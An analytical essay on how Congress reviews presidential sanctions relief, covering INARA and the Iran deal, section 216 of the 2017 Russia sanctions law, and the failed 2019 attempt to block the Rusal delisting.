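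Even a better argument would have needed a court to enforce it. Goldsmith doubted that Congress had standing (the right to sue) merely because a president had misread a statute. He was more confident that judges would find a way to avoid undoing a deal that Congress had failed to stop, especially after members had acted all summer as if the review had begun. The House Speaker, John Boehner, called a lawsuit "very possible". Obama issued the waivers on October 18 anyway, so in practice he determined when the review began and ended by deciding what he had to send.

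### What the review cost Obama

The review did not delay Obama, because the deal's own timetable, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015), was slower. The review ended on September 17, and even the longest wait possible under INARA would have ended on October 9. The deal took formal effect on October 18, 90 days after the UN resolution, and the negotiators may well have chosen the 90 days with INARA's limit in mind. The waivers became effective only on January 16, 2016, once inspectors had confirmed that Iran had carried out its first tasks.

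The review required much more effort and disclosure from the administration. Obama spoke with 70 members of Congress in August alone. Senator Bob Casey of Pennsylvania, who eventually supported the deal, took part in 40 briefings, meetings and discussions about it from April onward, according to the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group. Some members also won promises. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Finding That the President Has Not Complied with Section 2* (2015), Nita Lowey, a senior New York Democrat who still opposed the deal, said the administration had answered some of her concerns by committing more security assistance to Israel and the Gulf states.

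Two months of public argument do not seem to have turned voters decisively against the Iran deal, although the polls were confusing. Troy, in *The Iran Deal Hangover*, cites a Washington Post-ABC News survey from the first days after the deal. A slim majority supported the agreement, but two thirds doubted that it would keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and respondents disapproved of Obama's handling of Iran by 52 percent to 35. Werner and Riechmann judged that opposition never gained momentum over the summer. Four of the 46 members of the Senate Democratic caucus and 25 of the 187 House Democrats who voted on approval opposed the deal, too few to block it.

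A minority of 42 senators prevented a vote, but Obama and Reid presented the outcome as an endorsement of the deal. Reid said the Senate had "declared" that the agreement would stand, and Obama's *Statement on Senate Action on the Multilateral Agreement* (2015) described the senators as having voted to enable it. They had some grounds for this, since the deal had come through a long and public examination that its opponents had demanded. But the Council for a Livable World, which was pleased with the result, conceded that the deal would have failed if it had needed a treaty vote or a majority in both chambers. The 269 House votes against the deal would have been more than enough to stop it under a rule requiring congressional approval.

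The way Obama won may also have made the deal more vulnerable. He needed only a third of one chamber, so he could do without Republicans, and RUSI argues that the White House deliberately made the debate as partisan as possible to keep Democrats together. In September 2015, RUSI predicted that the deal's fate would depend on the next presidential election. *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) also lists the forced review among the causes of the American withdrawal, along with Obama's choice of a political commitment over a treaty. I don't blame the statute for much of this, though, because most Republican senators had signed a letter to Iran's leaders in March 2015, two months before INARA became law, warning that the next president might not support a deal.

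Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026) argues that the act meaningfully damaged the American negotiating position and did little for serious oversight. The damage to negotiations is plausible, because Iran had reason to discount promises that Congress might block, but the article names no term that American negotiators lost in 2015 as a result. The criticism about oversight seems too harsh. Goldsmith thought that Obama would have ignored Congress altogether without the act, whereas with it he disclosed a lot and members had to answer for their positions.

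### Leaving without a review

Trump had long attacked the deal, but his administration still certified Iran's compliance on July 17, 2017, under INARA, which called for a certification every 90 days. On October 13, he refused to certify, although international inspectors had continued to report that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. According to Voice of America's *Strengthening the JCPOA* (2017), he refused on the ground that the sanctions relief was not proportionate to what Iran had done.

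Skadden's *President Trump Decertifies JCPOA* (2017), a law firm's note to clients, explained that certification was a domestic matter between the president and Congress, and that despite the refusal, the United States would remain in the deal until one of them took further action. Trump kept the sanctions waivers in place for the time being.

The refusal opened a 60-day window in which Congress could use the expedited procedure to restore the sanctions. Republicans had the votes to pass such a bill, with 52 Senate seats and control of the House, and the president had just denounced the deal. But neither party's leaders introduced a bill before the deadline in mid-December. Shaver notes in *The Iran Deal Saga Continues* (2017) that Republican leaders were busy with a tax bill and that some Republican senators worried about antagonizing European allies.

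The design of the procedure probably contributed. The wording of the fast-track bill was fixed in advance, so it could only restore the sanctions. Corker and Cotton wanted to change the deal's terms, particularly the expiry dates on its limits, which required an ordinary bill and 60 votes. According to Voice of America, Trump was demanding that Congress amend INARA to toughen the deal and threatening to leave the deal if it did not.

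Trump did not need Congress to leave the deal. In his October 2017 speech, quoted in Eurasia Review's *Trump Blasts Iran As ‘Rogue Regime,’ But Stops Short Of Pulling Out*, he said American participation "can be canceled by me, as president, at any time". A month earlier, the Congressional Research Service's *Options to Cease Implementing the Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2017) had concluded that a president could reinstate the sanctions that came from executive orders, put companies back on the sanctions list and stop renewing the waivers, and was unlikely to need congressional approval for any of it.

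The sanctions waivers made leaving the deal especially easy. Each lasted 120 days or about six months, depending on the statute, so the president had to renew them several times a year to stay in the deal. Trump could restore the waived sanctions by letting the waivers expire. In May 2018 he announced the withdrawal and the return of sanctions. INARA did not require him to notify Congress in advance, observe a waiting period or submit a report justifying the decision.

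| Step | What INARA required |
|---|---|
| Entering the deal and waiving statutory sanctions (2015) | Full text, certifications, a verification report and a 60-day wait |
| Keeping the sanctions relief in place | A decision on certification every 90 days, with a fast route to restoring sanctions if the president refused |
| Leaving the deal and reimposing sanctions (2018) | No review period |

Each of these rules favored the sanctions over the deal, as most of the act's supporters intended. In 2015 few of them wanted to slow a president who restored sanctions. Congress could also have required notice and a waiting period before a withdrawal. That would have given the deal's defenders and the European governments a month or two to make their case, but they would still have needed two thirds of both chambers to override Trump's veto.

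## Section 216 of the 2017 Russia sanctions law

In 2017, Congress adapted INARA's review period to prevent a president from easing sanctions on Russia and getting nothing in return. Its concern in 2015 had been sanctions relief for Iran as part of a bad bargain.

Obama had imposed most of the Russia sanctions in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and intervened in eastern Ukraine. In late December 2016 he sanctioned two Russian intelligence agencies and closed two Russian government compounds in Maryland and New York. On January 6, 2017, American intelligence agencies reported that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election Trump had just won.

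Trump took office two weeks later. Within days the State Department was ordered to draft proposals for easing the sanctions, as the Yahoo News reporter Michael Isikoff told PBS that June. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Secretly Pressured State Dept To Lift Russia Sanctions* quotes Daniel Fried, the department's sanctions coordinator until February, as saying there was "serious consideration by the White House to unilaterally rescind the sanctions". Officials resisted and the effort failed, partly because of damaging news reports about senior members of the administration.

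When Isikoff's story came out, the Senate was about to vote on new sanctions against Iran. Democrats threatened to delay that bill unless Republicans agreed to add sanctions on Russia, according to Sanction Law's *Congress Seeks Review Process for Sanctions Easing. Precedent for the Future?*, a legal commentary written that month. McConnell then offered an amendment on behalf of the leaders of the Banking and Foreign Relations committees, including Corker and Cardin, who had negotiated INARA. The Russia provisions soon grew larger than the original Iran bill.

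The Senate adopted the amendment on June 14 by 97 votes to 2, according to *U.S. Senate Votes to Approve Tough New Sanctions Against Russia*, an announcement from Senator Jack Reed's office. It passed the bill the next day by 98 to 2, with Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, opposed, according to CNN's *Senate passes Russia sanctions bill, pushing back against Trump*. The House passed a final version, which also covered North Korea, by 419 to 3 on July 25, and the Senate accepted it two days later, again by 98 to 2.

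Republicans controlled both chambers, so they were voting to review the decisions of a president from their own party. The administration repeatedly tried to remove the 30-day review, but Valley News reported that congressional leaders were unmoved. Their last dispute was over a proposal by senators to put North Korea sanctions under a similar review, which the enacted law does not do. Trump signed the law on August 2, after it had passed with majorities large enough to override a veto.

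### What Congress kept from INARA and what it changed

| Feature | INARA | Section 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear agreement with Iran | A planned termination, waiver or major license |
| Notice | Within five days after the agreement | Before the president acts |
| Sanctions covered | Statutory sanctions on Iran | Statutory sanctions on Russia, including six executive orders that the 2017 law made statutory |
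| Review period | 30 days, or 60 in the summer of 2015 | 30 days, or 60 in any summer |
| Extra wait after passage and after a veto | 12 days, then 10 | The same |
| Expedited Senate procedure for the first vote | None | Partial |
| Later duties | Regular certifications and a fast route to restoring sanctions | None |

The new trigger was the most important change. INARA does not cover relief that a president grants on his own initiative, which is what Congress feared in 2017. Section 216 applies whether or not Russia has agreed to anything.

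Obama had created most of the Russia sanctions by executive order, so a freeze limited to statutory sanctions, like INARA's, would have let Trump revoke those orders. Section 222 of the law therefore provides that the sanctions in six of them "shall remain in effect". Ending the national emergency behind the orders would not remove these sanctions, because a statute now requires them.

Section 222 adds a condition for lifting sanctions imposed under those orders on a person or company for its conduct. The president must first notify Congress that the target has stopped the conduct, or has taken "significant verifiable steps" toward stopping, and that he has reliable assurances about its future behavior. This requirement is the closest the Russia law comes to the certifications in INARA, and the president himself judges whether it has been met.

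Section 216, like INARA, lets the president lift the sanctions if Congress does nothing, although Reed's office told the public that the amendment would prohibit Trump from lifting them "without Congressional approval".

### Which decisions need a report

The U.S. Congress' *Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act* requires a report before any of three actions:

- ending the application of a listed sanction
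- waiving a listed sanction for a particular person, which includes a company
- issuing a license that significantly alters American foreign policy toward Russia

The list covers sanctions under the Russia title of the 2017 law, the provisions of other laws that it amended, and two Ukraine-related laws of 2014. It also covers the six executive orders, of which four (13660, 13661, 13662 and 13685) respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine and Crimea and two (13694 and 13757) respond to hacking. Congress also included the ban on Russian access to the two closed compounds, which the administration was thinking of giving back.

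Any delisting under these authorities, however small, counts as a termination. Fried and Brian O'Toole, another former official who had worked on the sanctions, pointed out that the review therefore covers much more than major relief. In *The New Russia Sanctions Law*, they still called it probably the most important provision in the law. Because of the review, a plan to delist three companies, including the aluminum producer Rusal, reached the Senate floor in 2019.

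The license clause, however, does not refer to the list. Read literally, it covers a license under any Russia sanctions order if the license changes policy enough. Just Security's *Lifting Russia Sanctions* describes the clause in similarly broad terms.

### The report and the waiting periods

The president's report must describe the planned action, give the reasons for it and state whether he intends a significant change in policy toward Russia. If he does, the report must also describe the change, its expected effect on national security and the original purpose of the sanctions. If he does not, the two banking committees may still ask for the expected effect and the original purpose. The report can include a company's confidential business information only if the recipients promise to protect it or the company consents in writing.

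The report goes to party leaders in both chambers, the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations committees, and the House Financial Services and Foreign Affairs committees. If the president says he intends a significant change in foreign policy, Foreign Relations and Foreign Affairs lead the review. Otherwise, Banking and Financial Services do. A president can therefore steer a case toward the friendlier committee, although neither Senate committee can hold a resolution for long.

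The review period is 30 calendar days from the day the president submits the report, or 60 if he submits it between July 10 and September 7. The Congressional Research Service thought the similar extension in INARA was meant to allow for the August recess. Section 216 does not extend the period for the recess in late December.

As under INARA, the president may not act during this time unless Congress enacts a resolution of approval, and an enacted resolution of disapproval bars the action altogether. The same extra waits of 12 and 10 days can extend the delay to a maximum of 52 days, or 82 in summer.

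The statute fixes the wording of both resolutions. Each has a single operative sentence, with blanks for the date of the president's report and a short description of the action. Congress can use these resolutions to approve or reject sanctions relief, but not to approve it on condition that Russia does something first.

### What a Senate majority can force

| Step in the Senate | What it takes |
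|---|---|
| Introduce a resolution | The majority or minority leader, or a senator either one designates, during the review period |
| Remove it from committee | No vote; this happens automatically after 10 calendar days |
| Take it up on the floor | A simple majority, with no debate on the motion |
| End debate on it | Cloture, which needs 60 votes |
| Pass it | A simple majority |
| Override a veto | Two thirds of those voting, after at most 10 hours of debate |

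A minority leader with 51 votes can bring a resolution to the floor against the wishes of the majority leader and the committee chairman. If the first attempt fails, supporters may move to take it up again. Under INARA, opponents of a deal might have needed 60 votes to start the debate.

Section 216 sets no limit on the debate that follows, so 41 senators can still prevent a vote on passage. The omission looks deliberate, because the same subsection limits debate on a veto message, and INARA had already limited debate on bills to restore sanctions. The Senate applied the rules this way in the Rusal case in January 2019. Mining Weekly's *GOP senate backs end to sanctions on firms tied to Putin ally* reported that a simple majority was enough to begin debate, but that the 57 votes to end it fell short of the 60 needed.

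In the House, a leader of either party may introduce a resolution, and a committee loses control of it after 10 days. Section 216 does not then guarantee a floor vote on a resolution that began in the House. But if a resolution has already passed the Senate, House committees get only two days with it, and from the third legislative day after that the House can vote, without debate, on whether to take it up. If the House takes it up, it must vote on passage after two hours of debate. Determined opponents would therefore normally start in the Senate, where they need 60 votes.

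Congress would also have to act quickly. If a Senate leader introduces a resolution on the day the report arrives and the committee does nothing, about 20 days of an ordinary review period remain for both the Senate and the House to debate and vote.

Kovvali argued in *Using Congressional Rules to Shift the Balance of Power* in August 2017 that these rules mattered more than the waiting period. In Kovvali's view, they let a few leaders force action "even if Congress would rather just quietly let the matter go", which makes the threat of a congressional response more credible. This overstates the rules' effect in the Senate, where they can't force a vote on passage. But they can force a recorded vote there on whether to begin debate, which the president's opponents can win with a simple majority.

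### Relief that needs no report

Under the expedited procedure, congressional leaders may introduce a resolution only during the review period, which begins when the president submits his report, and the resolution must cite the report by date. If he doesn't submit one, Congress can't use section 216 to disapprove his action and would have to pass an ordinary bill. The law does not designate anyone to decide whether he should have submitted a report. There are three main ways a president can ease the pressure on Russia without submitting one.

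The president does not have to submit a license for review if he considers it too minor to alter policy. The law expressly exempts the "routine issuance" of licenses, a late addition made for good reason. Fried and O'Toole explained that the Treasury uses such licenses to limit the harm that sanctions do to Americans and allies, and to fix unforeseen effects. They wanted the Treasury to keep that flexibility and worried that even routine licenses could become caught up in political fights. Without the exemption, a firm that needed permission to wind down a contract might have had to wait a month or more. But the administration that issues a license also decides whether it is routine. The law includes no measure of significance, such as the value of the trade or the number of companies that benefit, and no rule on whether several small licenses should count together.

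A president can also generally revoke an order that section 222 does not list, or delist a company sanctioned only under such an order, without telling Congress first under section 216. This gap was small in 2017, but it has grown with every new order. *U.S. Sanctions on Russia* (Welt and Rennack 2024) lists nine later orders used against Russia over Ukraine and other foreign activities, two from Trump and seven from President Biden, and section 222 names none of them. The most important is Executive Order 14024 of April 2021, which covers matters from election interference to Russia's financial and energy sectors. The Treasury has used it for most Russia sanctions since then, according to a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2025).

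*No Oil Profits for Enemies (NOPE) Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Gallego's office of a bill to close this gap, says that section 216 covers only the sanctions in place when it became law. This is slightly too narrow, since the Treasury sanctioned Rusal in 2018, after the law passed, and the delisting still went to Congress. Coverage depends on the legal authority behind a sanction. The president chooses that authority when he imposes the sanction, and so also decides whether his successors will have to report to Congress before they lift it.

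Finally, a president can leave the sanctions in place but stop enforcing or updating them. Sanctions lose force as the target finds new suppliers, banks and front companies, unless the Treasury keeps adding these to its list. Section 216 covers terminations, waivers and licenses, but not a failure to add names. Even the sanctions that the 2017 law calls mandatory usually apply only to people the president "determines" have done something specified in the law. If he makes no determinations, he imposes no sanctions and does not have to report to Congress under section 216. New sanctions on Russia were on hold by August 2025, according to *Dropping the Baton* (2025), by the minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees.

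INARA's freeze goes further, because it also forbids the president to "refrain from applying" statutory sanctions under an agreement with Iran. Section 216 does not include that phrase. A ban on inaction would have been hard to apply to Russia anyway, because there was no agreement to show that the president was withholding sanctions on purpose.

### Trump's two signing statements

Trump issued two statements on the day he signed the law. In the formal one, he said that parts of section 216 conflicted with *Chadha*. He objected to the extra waiting periods of 12 and 10 days, which the two chambers can add by passing a resolution that the president has not signed, but he said he expected to honor them. He did not dispute the 30-day wait or Congress's power to block relief by enacting a resolution.

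The law professor Daniel Hemel had made this argument in *The Russia Sanctions Bill Is Unconstitutional*, published in Notice & Comment on the day of the House vote. Suppose the review period is about to end, and the House passes a resolution of disapproval by 218 to 217 and the Senate by 51 to 49. Americans could otherwise have resumed trading with the affected Russian companies the next day, but the votes keep that trade illegal for up to 22 more days, even if the president vetoes the resolution and Congress fails to override him. Two bare majorities have then changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, which *Chadha* forbids unless the measure becomes law in the regular way.

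Hemel also suggested that Congress could easily have fixed this by setting a flat wait of 52 days, which would have left the same time for a vote, a veto and an override attempt without making that time depend on an unsigned resolution.

Defenders of section 216 can argue that a joint resolution satisfies *Chadha* because it passes both chambers and goes to the president. This fully answers the objection to the power to block relief and explains why Trump did not challenge that power, but it does not answer the objection to the extra days, which begin before the president has signed or vetoed anything. Kovvali replied that INARA had used the same arrangement, that it gave Congress no real advantage and that Trump had promised to comply anyway. These points are true, but they show only that the issue is small. The extra days have not been tested, since neither the Iran deal in 2015 nor the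 Rusal delisting in 2019 led both chambers to pass a disapproval. If a court struck them down, the basic review period would probably survive, and Congress would lose only its protected time for an override.

In the other statement, Trump (2017) made a political case, calling the bill "seriously flawed", mainly because it encroached on his authority to negotiate. He wrote that the framers had put foreign affairs in the hands of the president, and that he could make "far better deals with foreign countries than Congress". He said he was signing for national unity, and that his administration had won the Treasury more freedom on routine licenses.

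Vickery (2019), in the Texas Law Review, argues that the president should have exclusive power over diplomacy and applies the idea to the 2017 law. The best precedent for exclusive power is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court let the president disregard a statute about how passports describe Jerusalem. Trump's formal statement cited the case against other parts of the 2017 law. Just Security explains that it does not help a president who wants to ignore the rules for lifting sanctions, because the Court based its decision on the power to recognize foreign governments, which belongs to the president alone. Sanctions restrict foreign commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. A president may negotiate freely with Russia, but he has no independent power to undo a trade restriction that Congress has written into law.

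Donald Wolfensberger of the Wilson Center, a research institute, thought the signing statement was fairly "boilerplate", according to NPR (Parks, 2017). He thought a real problem would arise only if a president defied the law and someone challenged him.

### Whether sanctions that are hard to lift lose their value

Trump's complaint about deals raises a practical problem, separate from the constitutional one. Sanctions can change a target's behavior only if the target expects them to end when it complies. If Russia thinks Congress will keep the sanctions regardless of what Russia does, it has less reason to make concessions. JD Vance, then a senator, made a similar argument in an April 2024 memo against a law restricting the release of frozen Russian state assets. According to Just Security, he warned that preventing a future president from ending or altering sanctions would undermine the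 prospects for a peace deal.

Fried and O'Toole supported the purpose of section 216 but took this risk seriously. In 2017, the agreed terms for relief were the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, which required Russian forces to leave eastern Ukraine and Ukraine to grant the region some autonomy. Fried and O'Toole wrote that if Congress demanded more after Russia had complied, the United States would weaken or lose its leverage, and Russia would have less incentive to reduce its attacks along the front line. They urged congressional leaders to say plainly that they would support lifting the Ukraine-related sanctions, except those over Crimea, once Russia had met its obligations under the agreements.

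They also gave the main reply, which was that section 216 strengthened the American and European position in talks over Ukraine. Before the law, Moscow had little reason to bargain because it could hope that Washington would drop the sanctions without getting anything in return, and section 216 made that harder. The law also preserved some flexibility by letting the president waive new Ukraine-related sanctions if Russia was "taking steps" to carry out the Minsk agreements, or any successor that Ukraine accepted.

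The objection and the reply both assume that Congress can stop the president, which it usually can't. A president who has reached a real settlement with Russia needs only 34 senators to sustain his veto of a resolution blocking the promised relief, or 41 to keep the resolution from reaching him. Russia would have little reason to doubt that he could lift the sanctions, though it might doubt that his successor would keep the bargain. The same votes would protect a president who wanted to lift the sanctions and get nothing in return. The bargaining objection is therefore stronger against an approval rule, or against the fixed conditions in the law Vance opposed, than against section 216.

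Russia never carried out the Minsk agreements, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. No president therefore had to ask Congress to let him ease sanctions as a reward for Russia's compliance, which left the argument unsettled.

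## The attempt to block the Rusal delisting, 2018–2019

Section 216 has been fully tested on the floor of both chambers only once, in January 2019, when the Treasury wanted to delist three companies tied to Oleg Deripaska, a Russian billionaire close to Putin: the aluminum producer Rusal, its parent company En+ Group, and EuroSibEnergo, a power company that En+ owns. Majorities in both chambers opposed the delisting, but the Treasury went ahead ten days after the last vote.

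### Sanctions that the Treasury suspended within two weeks

On April 6, 2018, the Treasury sanctioned seven Russian oligarchs, 12 companies they owned or controlled and 17 senior officials. It listed En+ because Deripaska owned about 70 percent of it, and Rusal because En+ controlled it. The Treasury relied on two of the Ukraine-related executive orders that Congress had written into law the year before, so it would have to report any delisting to Congress.

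Rusal was the world's second-largest aluminum producer. The price of aluminum jumped 20 percent, and at one point 35 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Russia Sanctions Test in the U.S. Senate*. The Treasury Department (2018) later acknowledged that Rusal subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would have faced imminent closure without sanctions relief.

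The Treasury granted the relief through general licenses. It issued the first of these along with the sanctions, as the law firm Cozen O'Connor noted, and then kept extending them. The Council on Foreign Relations says this suspended the sanctions within two weeks, and that the Treasury then looked for a way to avoid reimposing them. Mondaq's *US Indicates Intent to De-List Entities Owned or Controlled by Oleg Deripaska* also describes months of extensions that delayed the start of the sanctions.

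The licenses gave considerable economic relief without congressional review. Section 216 requires a report on any license that significantly alters American policy toward Russia, but the Treasury does not seem to have sent one. The delisting notice of December 2018 appears to be the only public letter of its kind, according to a commentary published with *OFAC Notification to Congress of its Intention to Terminate the Sanctions Imposed* (2018).

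The Treasury had a reasonable argument for treating the licenses as routine. They were temporary, they did nothing for Deripaska personally, and they kept pressure on him to give up control, because the full sanctions could return when a license expired. Using a license to hold off a penalty while the target negotiates is normal practice. But the Treasury described the April sanctions as among the most powerful it had ever imposed on particular targets, then removed much of their economic force without asking Congress. For Rusal's customers and workers, the April license probably mattered more than the January delisting.

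### What Deripaska gave up

The companies asked to come off the sanctions list soon after they were added. Lord Barker, a former British energy minister, led eight months of negotiations for them. On December 19, 2018, the Treasury notified Congress that it would delist all three in 30 days under a binding agreement. The agreement would last as long as Deripaska remained under sanctions.

| | Before | Under the agreement |
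|---|---|---|
| Deripaska's share of En+ | About 70 percent | 44.95 percent, with no increase allowed |
| His votes in En+ | No special limit | At most 35 percent |
| Independent directors of En+ | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Independent directors of Rusal | 6 of 18 | 8 of 14 |

Deripaska's stake in En+ was to fall in three ways. VTB, a Russian state bank, would take shares he had pledged as collateral for debts. Glencore, a Swiss commodities company, would exchange its Rusal shares for En+ shares, which would dilute his holding. He would donate other shares to a charitable foundation. He would receive no cash in return, and his future dividends would go into a blocked account.

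The limit on Deripaska's votes was stricter than the limit on his shares. A trust would cast his votes above 35 percent in the same way as the majority of the other shareholders. An independent third party would vote the shares that went to VTB and those of shareholders the Treasury had identified as having family or professional ties to him. Deripaska could still nominate four En+ directors, but they could not sit on the audit or nominations committees. He could nominate none at Rusal, whose chairman had to leave. En+ would keep 56.88 percent of Rusal, leaving Deripaska an indirect interest of about 26 percent.

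En+ and Rusal agreed to certify to the Treasury every month that they were complying with the agreement. They would also provide quarterly reports, board minutes and audits of their dealings with Oleg Deripaska. If they broke the agreement, the Treasury could put them back on the sanctions list.

In the notice, the Treasury described the delisting as "not intended to significantly alter U.S. foreign policy". Under section 216, that statement made the Senate Banking Committee the lead committee. Its Republican chairman, Mike Crapo of Idaho, supported the deal.

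### Whose behavior the sanctions were meant to change

The Treasury first argued that the sanctions on the companies had worked. It had listed them because of their owner, to reduce his stake and end his control, and they had agreed to both. Crapo made the same case in the debate of January 15, printed in the Congressional Record as *Disapproving the President's Proposal to Take an Action Relating to the Application*. He compared the agreement to a deferred prosecution, in which a company avoids punishment only while it keeps its promises. He argued that if companies that reform can't get off the list, they will go to court or evade the sanctions.

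Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said in the House debate that the sanctions were instead supposed to influence the Kremlin (*Disapproval of President's Proposal Relating to Application of Certain Sanctions*, Congressional Record, 2019). He saw no change that would justify relief, because Russia was still interfering in American politics through social media and the violence in eastern Ukraine continued.

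The Treasury's view fits the 2017 sanctions law better, because that law ties a target's delisting to the target's own conduct. It also creates a better incentive. An aluminum company cannot make Putin leave Ukraine, and if lifting its sanctions depends on his leaving, the company has little reason to get rid of its owner. But section 216 lets Congress disapprove a delisting for any reason, including that the timing is wrong.

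The harder question was whether Deripaska would lose control. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, pointed out that 35 percent of the votes can be enough to control a company. People and organizations affiliated with Deripaska would own another 28 percent. The Treasury answered that independent people would vote those shares, but Himes had asked three times who they were and got no names.

Menendez, by then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, objected that Deripaska would benefit financially. Deripaska would receive no cash, but he would settle a very large debt by giving shares to VTB, which was itself under limited American sanctions over Ukraine. In a letter quoted by The New York Times, Menendez also asked how the Treasury would keep Deripaska from exercising "informal influence" over Rusal. This was the right question, because although the written terms were strict,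 monthly certificates may not reveal a private conversation. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the Treasury naive about how Russia works and doubted that Deripaska would stop running Rusal.

The think tank nevertheless found one strong argument for the deal, that renewed sanctions would harm other countries. Europe bought almost half of Rusal's exports, and many European governments lobbied Congress for relief. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Ireland's foreign minister, Simon Coveney, was worried about jobs at Aughinish Alumina, an Irish company owned by Rusal. Johnny Isakson, a Georgia Republican, told the Senate that Sweden had called him to complain, "You all are killing us." Crapo and the Treasury also warned that Putin might nationalize Rusal, which would give the Kremlin complete control of it.

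Himes replied that there was no hurry, because aluminum was cheaper than before the sanctions. The lower price showed little about what renewed sanctions would do, since the licenses had been in place for most of the time since the sanctions were imposed. But it supported a short delay, because the Treasury could have extended the licenses for another month while Congress studied the deal.

### Three days to vote

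The notice arrived as Congress was leaving for the holidays. A partial government shutdown began three days later, and a new Congress took office on January 3, with Democrats in control of the House. A resolution introduced in December would have expired with the old Congress, and the new House committees were not yet organized to hold hearings. Section 216 made no allowance for the holidays, the shutdown, or the change of Congress.

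Schumer, now the Democratic leader in the Senate, introduced S.J.Res. 2, a resolution of disapproval, on January 4. He had not yet decided whether to support it, but he explained in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2019) that a resolution had to spend ten days in committee before he could bring it to the floor. If he had waited longer, the Senate could have lost its chance to vote. The Banking Committee lost control of the resolution on January 15, according to LegiScan's *US SJR2* (2019). That left both chambers three days of the 30-day review, counting the 15th.

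Democrats accused the administration of choosing the date to avoid scrutiny. The sources don't establish a motive, and the companies had been negotiating since April. But the timing helped the Treasury, which refused to make up for the lost time. Richard Neal of Massachusetts, the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, wrote to ask for a delay and received only a confirmation that the letter had arrived. Hoyer, now the House majority leader, asked Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin to wait until February 28. Mnuchin had not agreed when The Moscow Times published *Senate Puts Forward a Resolution to Keep Sanctions on Deripaska Companies*.

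In the second week of January, Mnuchin gave House members a classified briefing at the request of seven Democratic committee chairmen. On Tuesday, January 15, he urged Senate Republicans at their private lunch to vote against the resolution. He said afterward that sanctions "shouldn't be a political issue", according to the Associated Press (2019).

That afternoon Schumer moved to take up the resolution. McConnell, the majority leader, called it a "political stunt" and moved to set Schumer's motion aside. The Senate rejected McConnell's motion, 42 to 57, and then agreed to take up the resolution, 57 to 42. Section 216 had let Schumer start the debate against the wishes of the majority leader and the committee chairman.

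Ending debate still required 60 votes. On Wednesday morning, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record's *Disapproving the President's Proposal to Take an Action Relating to the Application* (2019), Schumer appealed for two or three more Republican votes. McConnell told his colleagues not to overrule career officials on a "highly technical" decision. Democrats were optimistic about reaching 60, but no senator changed sides, and cloture failed, again 57 to 42.

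Eleven Republicans voted for cloture: John Boozman, Susan Collins, Tom Cotton, Steve Daines, Cory Gardner, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy, Martha McSally, Jerry Moran, Marco Rubio and Ben Sasse. So did 46 members of the Democratic caucus, all but Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who was absent. The other 42 Republicans voted no. All of them except Rand Paul had voted for the 2017 law or joined the Senate after it passed.

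The House passed an identical resolution on Thursday, January 17, the last day of the review, by 362 votes to 53, with 136 Republicans in favor. House leaders used a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Nobody defended the delisting during the debate. Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, controlled the other side's 20 minutes, but he supported the resolution and left most of his time unused.

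The lopsided vote probably exaggerates how many House Republicans were willing to defeat Trump. Bloomberg's *Republicans Go Against Trump to Back Bid to Keep Deripaska Sanctions* (2019) pointed out that they could support the measure knowing the Senate had already stopped it. A Republican could therefore look tough on Russia without imposing any policy on the president. Congress also lost its bargaining power because the Senate voted first. Hoyer told the House that the Treasury had decided to go ahead with the delisting once the Senate fell short of 60 votes, so his request for more time had failed before the House voted.

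Schumer tried again that day, asking the Senate to vote immediately on the House resolution, with 60 votes required for passage, according to the Congressional Record. He said it was only two votes short, presumably because Gillibrand had returned. McConnell objected, and the review period ended at midnight.

The Treasury delisted the three companies on Sunday, January 27 (International Trade Insights, 2019). The general license that had given them time to reorganize was due to expire the next day, according to Willkie's *Rusal and two other energy companies removed from SDN list* (2019).

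### If three more senators had voted for cloture

If 60 senators had voted for cloture, the Senate would almost certainly have passed the resolution, and the House was ready to pass it too. Trump would very likely have vetoed it, since his Treasury secretary had just spent a week lobbying against it. The table compares the actual votes with the number needed to override a veto at the same attendance.

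| Chamber | Votes for the resolution's side | Votes needed to override | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate (99 voting) | 57 | 66 | 9 short |
| House (415 voting) | 362 | 277 | 85 to spare |

If Gillibrand had attended and three more Republicans had switched, the attempt to block the delisting would have had 61 votes, six short of the 67 needed to override a veto with every senator voting. An override would have required 20 of the 53 Republicans. Schumer had 11, and he would have had to persuade nine more who had just opposed him on two consecutive days.

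To sustain a veto in the House, 86 of the 136 Republicans who voted for the resolution would have had to switch. That is a large number, but voting for the resolution was easy, and voting to override Trump would have been much harder. Whether they would have switched didn't matter in the end, because the Senate alone could sustain a veto.

The extra waiting periods would have delayed the delisting only slightly. If both chambers had passed the resolution on January 17 and Trump had used all 12 days before vetoing it, Congress would then have had ten days for an override, and the Treasury could have acted on February 9, 13 days later than it did. If he had vetoed it the next day, January 18, the Treasury could have acted on January 29, two days later than it did. In either case, the Treasury would probably have extended the license to cover the gap.

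Even if Congress had overridden a veto, the full sanctions might not have returned. The resolution would have barred the Treasury from ending the sanctions, but it did not mention the licenses. The Treasury could have tried to keep extending them, although it would have had trouble calling a license routine if it was meant to replace a delisting that Congress had forbidden. The Council on Foreign Relations thought that blocking the deal would have created a great risk of new price spikes. That risk depended heavily on what the Treasury did with the licenses, and the Treasury had shown in April that it would use them to calm the market.

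Section 216 also gave Congress no way to improve the deal. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that senators might have let the Treasury keep the sanctions suspended, with instructions about when to reimpose them, or made the administration take other measures against Russia first. Either idea would have required an ordinary bill.

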